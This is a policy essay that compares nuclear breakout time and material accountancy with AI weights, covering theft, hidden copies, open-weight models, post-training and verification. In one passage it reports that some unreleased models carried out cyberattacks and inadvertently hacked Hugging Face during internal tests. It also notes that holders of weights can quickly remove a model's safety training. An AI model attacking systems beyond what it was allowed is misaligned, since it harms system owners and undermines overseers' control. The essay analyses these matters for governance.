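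The government's best-known attempt to enforce the rule came in March 1979, when it sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing Howard Morland's article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) blocked publication. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large, sophisticated industry and skilled scientists. But he worried that it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and develop one sooner, and wrote that "time itself may be very important".

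Warren also observed that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American explosion, and he took this as a sign that the information was not easy to obtain. Another possible explanation follows from his own remark about industry, which is that some countries may have known how the weapon works but been unable to build it.

The government kept the article out of print for about eight months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at another national laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources that gave the secret away. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. After a newspaper published a second letter, from a private citizen, the government gave up, and the magazine ran Morland's article in November.

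In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists understood that no single secret, however well kept, could stop the bomb from spreading. The materials were easier to control, because only two isotopes are suitable for a bomb's core and one of them does not occur in nature. Governments therefore concentrated on preventing many states from accumulating those materials, while secrecy could at best slow a programme down.

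A thief who has trained weights needs little else to use them. The parties to an AI agreement therefore should not treat weights like bomb designs, assuming that they will leak and concentrating on whatever else a thief would need.

### Where the comparison fails

Libya had a warhead design for about two years but could do nothing with it, whereas someone who obtained a finished model could run it immediately on one or two servers. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the computing power available for building AI models. But running one copy takes a tiny fraction of that power, and companies and universities in many countries own suitable machines.

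Access to chips would still limit what the thief could do, because running ten thousand copies at once would take a large data centre. Restricting chips would therefore do more to limit the scale of misuse than to prevent it.

In another respect, secrecy should work better for weights than it did for bomb designs. Guarding a design achieves little if three good physicists can produce another in three years, but an outsider who could not steal a frontier model would need the money and chips for a comparable training run. A developer with good security could therefore keep its weights from others for longer than the American government kept Morland's article out of print.

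That protection weakens with time. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, report that the compute needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching the performance of a run that used $80 million of compute would take about $10 million of compute two years later. The estimate is for the field as a whole, and a rival would benefit only if it knew the improved methods.

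Training methods may be a closer match to a weapon design than weights are. RAND describes them as design know-how. A departing employee can carry away a training method, as with a bomb design, and another team may discover it independently. The method is also useless until someone applies a great deal of compute to it. In this version of the analogy, the training method corresponds to the weapon design and the weights to the finished weapon, though weights, unlike a weapon, can be copied.

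The remaining difference is skill. Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a fission weapon, but that most technical people thought the understanding behind them was much harder to pass on. Iran's experience supports this view, since it had several foreign designs but still recruited more than a dozen foreign scientists, according to the Israeli officials.

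A person who runs a copied model needs much less help, because the weights already contain the results of its developers' skill. Running a very large model efficiently does take some engineering, and a model copied straight after its first training run would still need post-training to be useful. But a person can use the weights without understanding why they work. The thief doesn't gain the ability to make the next model, because downloading a model teaches very little about training one. The Livermore physicists, by contrast, had learned how to design a bomb by the time they finished.

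### Product and design in one file

Enriching uranium is slow and costly, and nobody can copy the enriched material. A weapon design costs less to produce and is easy to copy. Trained weights are expensive to produce, like enriched uranium, but easy to copy, like a weapon design.

| | Weapons-grade uranium | Weapon design | Trained weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making the first | about 5,360 SWU for one bomb, from natural uranium | about three person-years at Livermore | weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips |
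| Making the second | the same again | copying the documents | about eleven minutes to transfer 800 gigabytes |
| What the holder still needs | a working device | material, workshops and skilled people | a server or two and electricity |

Five states that each want a bomb's worth of uranium have to do about 26,800 SWU of enrichment between them, whether or not they cooperate. If the same five states want a frontier model, only one of them has to train it, and copying the weights to the other four takes about 44 minutes in total.

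RAND warned in an earlier study that an attacker who stole a model's weights could misuse them almost without restraint. A spy who copied a bomb design still left his government to make the fissile material, which was the expensive part of the programme and something inspectors could watch for. Stolen weights have already been trained, so inspectors watching for large training runs would see nothing unusual in the thief's country.

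A state's breakout time would then depend partly on how well others protect their weights. A government with no large data centre might need many years to train a prohibited model itself, but it might obtain one within days if a foreign developer protected its files badly. The closest nuclear parallel is Iran's plan to buy highly enriched uranium abroad, but that sale would have left the seller with less uranium, and the uranium's owner might have noticed. An AI agreement would need rules on how its members store weights as well as limits on what they train. Even so, counting or removing known copies would give little reassurance, because a hidden copy works just as well.

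The most useful time to intervene is therefore before the weights exist. Outsiders have a chance of noticing a large training run, and the people running it can still stop. Afterwards, other governments have to rely on the developer's security and, for large-scale uses, on the limited supply of chips.

Publishing the weights removes the need to steal them. Warren feared that Morland's article would help some country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, but that country would still have had to build the industry to make one. A developer that publishes a capable model gives away the capability itself. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act might already apply if a model's weights contain nuclear weapons information that users could extract. On their reading, only the outputs of a closed model might be restricted data, because its developer can filter them, while the weights of an open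 model could themselves be "born secret". They draw this from the Progressive ruling, which is not binding on other courts, so the legal position is unsettled. Whether or not the Act applies, their practical point is that the government would have to evaluate the model before release, because it could not take the weights back.

Weights lose some of their value faster than bomb designs. The Chinese warhead design was still worth smuggling 35 years after the test, but open-weight models trail closed ones by only months on Epoch AI's hacking index, so a thief who wanted a commercial lead would soon lose it. An agreement that prohibits a model because of what it can do has a different problem, because a stolen copy keeps its abilities however old it gets. The copy becomes less dangerous only if defences improve, for example when companies fix the software flaws it could exploit.

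## What copying does to a clock based on counting material

A kilogram of uranium can be in only one place at a time. Inspectors in Iran relied on this to notice missing material, and negotiators relied on it to be sure that uranium shipped abroad no longer shortened Iran's path to a bomb. Like enriched uranium, trained weights store work already done, but they can be copied to any number of places.

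### How inspectors notice missing uranium

In material accountancy, inspectors start with the weight of uranium in a plant at the beginning of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the weight they find at the end. Specialists call the difference "material unaccounted for".

Enrichment sorts uranium atoms without creating or destroying any, so the amount of uranium that comes out should match the amount that went in. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, enriches some of it to 3.67 percent uranium-235 and leaves tails at 0.3 percent. It should produce 122 kg of product and 878 kg of tails. If the operator hides 10 kg of the product, the total is only 990 kg. The operator could replace the missing weight with 10 kg of natural uranium, but the product would then measure about 3.43 percent instead of 3.67. An inspector who checks both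 weight and enrichment can detect either method.

No scale is perfect, so the difference is rarely exactly zero, and at a very large plant the normal error can exceed a bomb's worth of material. Iran's permitted plant was too small for that to matter much. It could produce roughly 980 kg of low-enriched uranium a year, so a 1 percent error would be about 10 kg, and a bomb takes about 740 kg of that material. Errors matter more as enrichment rises. At 60 percent enrichment, a bomb takes only 42 kg, so a 1 percent error in a 440 kg stock is about a tenth of a bomb's worth.

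Material accounting shows only whether what a state declares is correct, and a state could omit some uranium from its declaration. The IAEA therefore also tries to detect undeclared material anywhere in a country. It put much more effort into this in the 1990s, after discovering secret nuclear activities in states that had already agreed to declare everything, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. Checking that a declaration is complete is hard, but inspectors have some physical evidence to work with, because making a hidden stock of enriched uranium requires mined ore and leaves behind a much larger weight of tails.

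### Why removing uranium lengthened the clock

Iran cut its stockpile by about 98 percent to reach the 300 kg of gas that the JCPOA allowed. It sent most of the surplus to Russia by ship in December 2015 and received natural uranium in return. By the earlier calculation, this step lengthened breakout time from about five months to nearly twelve.

The removal worked because Iran could replace the lost enrichment work only by doing it again. Producing a bomb's worth of 3.67 percent uranium requires about 3,440 separative work units (SWU), which would have taken the 5,060 permitted centrifuges about nine months.

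The clock would also have worked reasonably well if Iran had cheated a little. Each hidden kilogram of 3.67 percent uranium would have saved Iran 4.66 SWU, so a secret stock of 50 kg would have shortened breakout time by just under three weeks. To get back to five months, Iran would have had to hide about 540 kg, more than two and a half times the uranium in its permitted stock. A small accounting failure would therefore have led to a small error in the clock, which negotiators could allow for with a slightly lower limit.

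### One hidden copy

In a hypothetical AI equivalent, a developer needs six months to build a prohibited model with the chips an agreement lets it keep: four to train a base model and two for post-training. It already has the base model, so its breakout time is two months. The other parties want six, and the developer agrees to delete the base model. It declares 20 copies on servers and backup drives, and inspectors watch it erase all of them.

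If the deleted copies were the only ones, breakout time is now six months. If an engineer kept another copy on a drive in a safe, the developer can load it within hours, and breakout time is still two months.

The table sets this beside a state that has 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and one bomb's worth of 3.67 percent uranium.

| Share removed | Breakout time, uranium | Breakout time, weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
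| None | 5 months | 2 months |
| Half | 9.6 months | 2 months |
| 95% | 13.7 months | 2 months |
| All | 14.1 months | 6 months |

Halving a uranium stockpile halves the work stored in it, so every shipment out of the country lengthens breakout time. Twenty copies of a model store the same work as one, so a cap on the number of copies, which might seem the natural equivalent of the 300 kg limit on uranium, would not change breakout time unless the cap were zero. A cap could still be worth having because fewer copies give thieves fewer targets.

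Inspectors could easily confirm that a declared file is the right one by computing its fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if even one weight changes, and comparing it with the fingerprint on record. This is more exact than any check of a cylinder of uranium gas. But copying a file doesn't change it, so the fingerprint would match whether the developer had made no copies or a thousand.

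Production records wouldn't reveal the extra copies either. At a uranium plant, the amount of feed limits how much product the operator can have. Training records could show that the developer made one model and how much compute that took, but they wouldn't limit how many copies could exist. Sending the weights abroad, as Iran sent its gas to Russia, wouldn't show whether the sender had kept a copy.

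Other governments then have to guess whether a hidden copy exists. If they estimate a 10 percent chance, the average breakout time in the example is 5.6 months, close to the target, but the actual time is either six months or two. A government that needs three months to respond would have to plan for two. It also has no good way to estimate the chance of a hidden copy.

Inspectors might be able to vouch for the number of copies of a future model if they were in the data centre before the training run began and watched every storage device and outgoing connection from then on. For models that already exist, it is too late to do this, and nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

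### Iran's unverified stockpile

Inspectors can also lose track of physical stock. The IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared sites until Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran then had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60 percent material. The agency says it cannot provide any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts.

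The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to Ynetnews' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*, so inspectors have missed about seventeen. In September 2025 Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for letting them back in. It cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board asked for a report on the stockpile. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that, after the attacks and with threats continuing, normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

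Iran's foreign minister said in March that the uranium was "under the rubble" and that there was "no plan" to recover it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nobody outside Iran can confirm this. A month earlier, the IAEA had told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the complex had come under illegal attack.

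Inspectors have also never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's November report, which says the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

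In the same report, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* adds that the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

Conservation of mass helps inspectors only if they can weigh the material. War or a government's refusal to let them in can end accountancy overnight, and an AI agreement would be just as exposed to both. It would be wrong to assume that outsiders can always count uranium or that they can never count weights.

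But the two losses differ in size. The IAEA's 440.9 kg counts only the uranium, not the fluorine in the gas, so it would make ten bombs at 42 kg each. Shafaq News, citing a Reuters account of the agency's June report, also gives an estimate of about ten weapons. The Congressional Research Service gives the same 440.9 kg as the weight of the gas, which would make only six or seven. Even if Iran further enriched all the gas it had in June 2025, including the barely enriched part, it would have enough for only about 25 bombs, assuming 0.3 percent tails.

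Other governments can plan around a number like that. Iran may have divided the uranium among several sites, but this doesn't increase the total. If it sold enough for one bomb, it would have enough for one fewer. Iran would also need working centrifuges to enrich the rest, at about 130 SWU per bomb. If inspectors eventually reach the cylinders, they can weigh them, measure the enrichment and calculate how much is missing to within a small error.

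Suppose a developer shuts inspectors out of its data centre for a month, then lets them back in, and they find the declared file unchanged. No measurement of that file could show whether someone copied it during that month. The inspectors also couldn't put an upper limit on the number of copies, because anyone who has one can make more and pass them on while keeping their own.

Inspectors who lose access to uranium can therefore largely repair their accounts when they return, but a single gap in monitoring weights damages the accounts permanently.

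### What limits copying

Copying weights takes few resources, but the holder still has to get the file out, keep others from finding it and have enough chips to run the model.

Weight files have grown along with models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz, which makes a 5.6-terabyte file at two bytes per weight. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer it in about 75 minutes. Storing each weight in half a byte, with some loss of accuracy, cuts the file to 1.4 terabytes and the transfer to about 19 minutes. Either version would fit on drives one person could carry out in a bag.

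A developer could slow a thief by capping how much data leaves its network. At ten megabits per second, copying out the 5.6-terabyte file would take 52 days. But a company that sells a model's answers has to send data out all the time. If it sends 100 billion fragments of text a day at about four bytes each, that is 400 gigabytes a day, so the file equals two weeks of normal traffic. A thief who hid the file in a tenth of that traffic would need between four and five months. A cap is worth having because it gives security staff much longer to notice the theft.

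A cap on outgoing data protects a developer from spies and hackers, but in a breakout the violator is the developer itself or its own government, and whoever runs the network can lift the cap. The cap would be useful in an agreement only if inspectors controlled the outgoing connections, much as the IAEA put seals on Iran's stored centrifuges, and also checked what people carried out of the building.

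Strong security would lengthen the breakout time of states that have to steal a model, but it would not stop an owner from keeping a spare copy. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights set out five security levels. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that protection against the most capable attackers would take significantly more investment over the following years. It also advised developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, which would also give inspectors fewer places to watch.

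Chips are a firmer limit because they can't be copied, but a shortage of them only restricts how many copies of a model someone can run. That helps if the parties fear a model doing the work of thousands of researchers at once, but does little about dangers that need only a few copies. Some of those dangers don't require a data centre. In one test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped, at costs of roughly $1,000.

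Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a hidden stock keeps its value. A hidden model loses value with age only if developers keep training more capable ones, so an agreement that stopped such training would also preserve the value of any copy hidden before it took effect.

Better training methods would make the hidden copy less important, but mainly by shortening breakout time even without it. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years after the deal in the example above, and applied to post-training too, the developer's breakout time would drop from six months to about three weeks from scratch, and from two months to about one week with the hidden copy. The copy would then save about two weeks instead of four months.

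### The floor set by open-weight models

Even without cheating, an agreement on uranium could not have set Iran's starting point below natural uranium, which Iran can mine. With no enriched stock, the 5,060 permitted centrifuges would have needed about 14 months to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb, and a stricter stockpile limit could not have lengthened that time.

The counterpart in AI is the best open-weight model. An agreement can require developers to delete their own models, but they can download a published one the next day. Limits on weights therefore can't make breakout time longer than the time it takes to get from the best published model to the prohibited capability. If a published model already has the capability, breakout time is roughly the time it takes to download the model and set it up.

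Natural uranium stays at 0.711 percent uranium-235, but the open-weight floor rises with every strong release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far that floor lies below the best closed models that the public can use. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a closed model had reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general measure of capability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

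The gap depends on when models are released. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. When they were released, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index, with a typical gap about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on private tests than on public ones.

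| What was compared | Lag behind closed models | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open-weight model | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, best US open-weight model | 177 days | Raschka |
| Average on a general index since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3 on a hacking index | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
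| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between public and private test results suggests that public tests overstate the ability of some open-weight models. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, but they can't easily do so for questions they haven't seen. The three-month estimate for Kimi is therefore probably too short. However, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that another Artificial Analysis index ranked Kimi ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. The estimates depend a good deal on the index, but all of them fall between three and ten months.

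None of these lags is a breakout time. Kimi's 93-day lag measures how long ago the leading closed developer was at Kimi's level. A state starting from Kimi with fewer chips might need much longer to catch up, while a company that already knew the right methods might need less time. Cursor, for example, did well by post-training an earlier Kimi model. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the floor and the labs' most capable internal models is probably larger than the table shows.

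The parties could try to stop the floor from rising by banning the publication of weights above some level, but the ban would have to cover both the United States and China. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese and about three months ahead of Amazon Ergo, so an American ban alone would not affect the floor. A Chinese ban alone would slow its rise until American developers passed Kimi's level. Even if every developer obeyed, a ban would apply only to future releases. Kimi's weights have been public since 4 November, so any breakout time negotiators agree on now would have to be measured from Kimi's level or higher.

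## The steps after training compared with weaponization

An AI breakout clock can start no earlier than the best published model. Negotiators also have to decide where the clock stops. The Iran clock stopped before weaponization. An AI clock could likewise stop when training ends, or it could run until someone can use the model for whatever the agreement prohibits.

### What remains after a training run

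After the first training run, the developer post-trains the model. Staff then have to test it, because nobody can tell from the weights alone what a model can do. They build tools around it, such as software that lets it run programs or keep working on a long task. They also need inference compute, which may mean one server or a whole data centre, depending on how many copies they run. For some harms, people then have to do physical work, for example in a laboratory.

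Safeguards add little to this list of steps. Someone who holds the weights can remove a model's safety training quickly and cheaply, and the developer doesn't have to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "helpful only" version without safeguards that exists during training.

Post-training is hard to classify as either part of training or a step like weaponization. For a model like Composer 2.5, where later training took most of the compute, a breakout time that ended with the first run would leave out most of the work, like an estimate for Iran that ended before the uranium reached reactor grade. Training therefore has to be counted as ending with the last stage that uses a great deal of compute, including reinforcement learning. The steps after that, which use less compute, are the ones that resemble weaponization.

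### How long the steps take

Developers rarely publish the date on which a leading model's training ended, but some disclose when their staff began using it. Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely, to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Wide use began on 24 February 2026. Most of Anthropic's published test results are for the final version, which came later, so staff apparently began using the model before its training had finished.

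The intervals before release are longer.

| Model | Interval | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | about 6 months | Internal use before the public launch |
| GPT-5 | 3 weeks | Outside testers' access before the launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 weeks | Wide internal use before the April 2026 announcement |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | nearly 7 weeks | From outside testers' findings on an early version to the November 2026 release |

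The figures for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Mythos Preview come from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), who caution that OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 internally for longer than three weeks. The last row is the time from 23 September, when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made its observations, to Anthropic's release on 9 November. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

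A violator could move faster than these intervals suggest. The companies spent them partly on safety tests and on preparing a product for customers, and a government breaking an agreement could skip much of that work. The 24-hour review is a better guide to the minimum, though the review was optional, so the minimum could be shorter still.

Estimates of the time needed for weaponization range from weeks to two years. The steps after training would take an AI developer in a hurry about as long as the shortest of these estimates, or less, closer to the one to three weeks the IAEA allows for turning enriched uranium compounds into bomb components.

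### Sites, staff and overlap with ordinary work

Weaponization takes specialists and workshops, and Israel found and bombed some of those workshops in 2025. After a training run, the developer needs no new building, because the same staff carry on in the same offices and use the same data centre.

AI developers also carry on with much the same work after training. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists what they use models for internally: AI research, engineering, producing training data, evaluating other models, safety research and maintaining infrastructure. Preparing a model for a prohibited use would involve several of these. Some nuclear weapons work is also dual-use, but there are few innocent explanations for simulating the implosion of a uranium core. By contrast, an engineer who tests whether a model can break into a computer may be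 doing what a safety regulator wants.

The finished product doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Outsiders see little of the steps after training. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than the Mythos 5 it had already released. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that staff were using Model 2 heavily. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic had no plans to release it. If a model is never released, other governments can't use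 its launch as a late signal.

In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep the models internal, and 20 percent expected a public release.

Current law provides only a little oversight of internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Mythos Preview went from wide internal use to public announcement in six weeks, so a quarterly report could have missed the whole period. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the rules blur the line between research, which is exempt, and deployment, which is not. A company could therefore run a working system internally without triggering any obligation.

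### What can run in parallel

A state can do nearly all of weaponization before or during enrichment. The steps after training also overlap with training, though they seem less suited to an early start because nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers save snapshots of a model during training and can test each one, as Anthropic does. They can also build tools with an older model and swap in the new one when it is ready.

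The steps after training can overlap with training more than weaponization overlaps with producing the uranium. A model three-quarters of the way through training may already have the prohibited capability, whereas half the uranium needed for a bomb is not enough to make one.

### Three kinds of harm

How much time is left after training depends on what the parties fear. The table sets weaponization beside three uses of a finished model.

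| | Weaponization | Cyberattack and codebreaking | Biological weapon | Automated AI research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Weeks to two years | Possibly none; weeks if experts must check the result | At least as long as the laboratory work | Months of continuous use |
| People and sites | Specialists and workshops | A small team and a few servers | Skilled staff and a laboratory | A developer's staff and a large data centre |
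| Visibility | Low | Very low | Low | Chips visible, their purpose hidden |
| Parallel with the main step | Nearly all of it | Testing of early versions; tools | Preparing the laboratory | Early versions can already do research |
| Overlap with legitimate work | Some | Nearly complete, since defenders look for the same flaws | Large | Complete |

#### Cyberattacks and cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates.

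Without those dates, nobody outside the companies can calculate how long after training the discoveries came. They came before any release, so measuring from training to public release would overstate the time they took. The companies also described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. That could mean that exploiting them would take much more work, or only that very few people know what they are.

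An earlier case gives a better idea of the human work involved. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. Researchers spent weeks validating the results, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026).

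Those weeks are a poor guide to how long an attacker would need. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, notes that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can check it by running the code. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, and experts have to examine whether the claim is even stated correctly. A violator would most want an attack that works outright, and that kind takes the least time to check.

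Some of the harm can happen during testing. SC Media reports that three Anthropic models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face in July. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes staff at both companies who think some models are too dangerous ever to release. These fears are weaker evidence than the incidents, but they also concern unreleased models.

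Defenders need much longer than this. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to newer cryptographic standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems sooner. Even these two rich companies, which know exactly what the problem is, may need up to seven months.

#### Biological weapons

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts whose talent is the limiting factor in developing new ones. In either case, someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

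Making a biological weapon with the model's help is the closest match to weaponization. The work takes time and skilled people, but it needs only a small site that is hard to tell from a legitimate one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A group could also equip its laboratory and hire staff before the model was ready, but it couldn't begin the work that depended on the model.

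The steps after training do cause a delay, but it may not last, because part of it comes from a scarcity of expertise and a more capable model would supply more of that expertise. By contrast, Iran's weaponization work didn't get easier as its uranium became more enriched.

#### Automated AI research

An agreement might also prohibit a model that can do most of the work of building its successors. Such a model is dangerous only with sustained use. Delaney and colleagues note that it would need extensive access to a company's code and training infrastructure, and compute for its experiments. A thief with two servers would therefore gain little from it.

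Current models don't seem to have reached this point. METR thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research. 吕 reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on an Anthropic test of 449 real research problems from inside the company, and that Anthropic estimates a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85 percent.

AI models already speed up this work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. The estimated speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and dropping to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models.

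For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access, including private performance data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR reports that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors.

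Anthropic and METR didn't agree on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days later. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in 113 days as it used to make in more than seven months. If a willing company and a friendly evaluator need that long to disagree in public, rival governments would probably not settle the same question while it still mattered.

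### The case for stopping the clock when training ends

American officials left weaponization out of their estimates of Iran's breakout time because they couldn't count on it to cause any delay. The same reasoning applies to AI if the steps after training are short and hidden, as they are for cyberattacks.

Governments that overestimate how long the steps after training take may act too late. Suppose a prohibited training run takes four months, and other governments confirm it after one month and need three months to stop it. If they count only the time until training ends, they know they have to act at once. If they add two months for testing and tool-building, they may spend two months negotiating first, and their measures take effect at the end of the sixth month. If the later steps take only a week, the developer has had a usable model for more than seven weeks by then.

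Copying makes the mistake worse, because a late response can't reach weights already stored elsewhere. Daley writes that discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training runs and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious ones.

Training is also the step outsiders are most likely to see. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that other countries can probably see and sabotage frontier projects as long as these need many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

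There is a good argument for stopping the breakout clock even before training ends, because a training run produces a usable snapshot whenever the developer saves one, while enrichment produces a bomb's worth of material only at the end. If a snapshot saved at the end of the third month can already do what the agreement prohibits, a clock that runs until training ends a month later overstates breakout time by a month. Since nobody can predict exactly when a capability will appear, the end of training is best treated as the latest possible stopping point.

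Daley points out that extra compute at inference can add new capabilities, so a state could break out from a permitted model without any prohibited training run. A breakout clock based on training would never start in that case. The Iran clock missed sneak-out in a similar way.

### Whether later bottlenecks leave usable warning time

The opposing view is that a trained model does little harm until someone runs it on a large scale or acts on its answers in the physical world, and that both take time other governments could use to respond.

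Prices give a rough idea of the scale of inference. Anthropic charges $40 for every million tokens (fragments of text) that Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 writes. A copy writing 50 tokens a second continuously would cost about $170 a day. Ten copies would cost about $12,000 for a week, and 10,000 copies about $52 million for a month, not counting the charge for the text they read. Outsiders could not notice the smaller run, but the larger one would take the work of a large data centre, which they might notice.

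Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Their conclusion covers running models as well as developing them. Their scheme needs special verification hardware inside the data centres and a jointly checked facility that can process the results without revealing secrets.

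That would give real warning about automated research, which needs compute month after month. A violator could expel the inspectors, but that would itself be a signal, as it was when Iran ended the JCPOA's extra monitoring in 2021. The weakness is that permitted data centres also routinely do research, so inspectors would have to tell whether a lab was using a permitted or a prohibited model for the same kind of work.

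The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks. As the cheap attacks on Firefox showed, a single serious attack needs little inference, so a limit on large-scale use would stop only a campaign of thousands of attacks. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model supports this. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company rated the model's cyber abilities "critical" and at first limited the strongest of them to trusted testers, a restriction that would not apply to anyone holding the weights.

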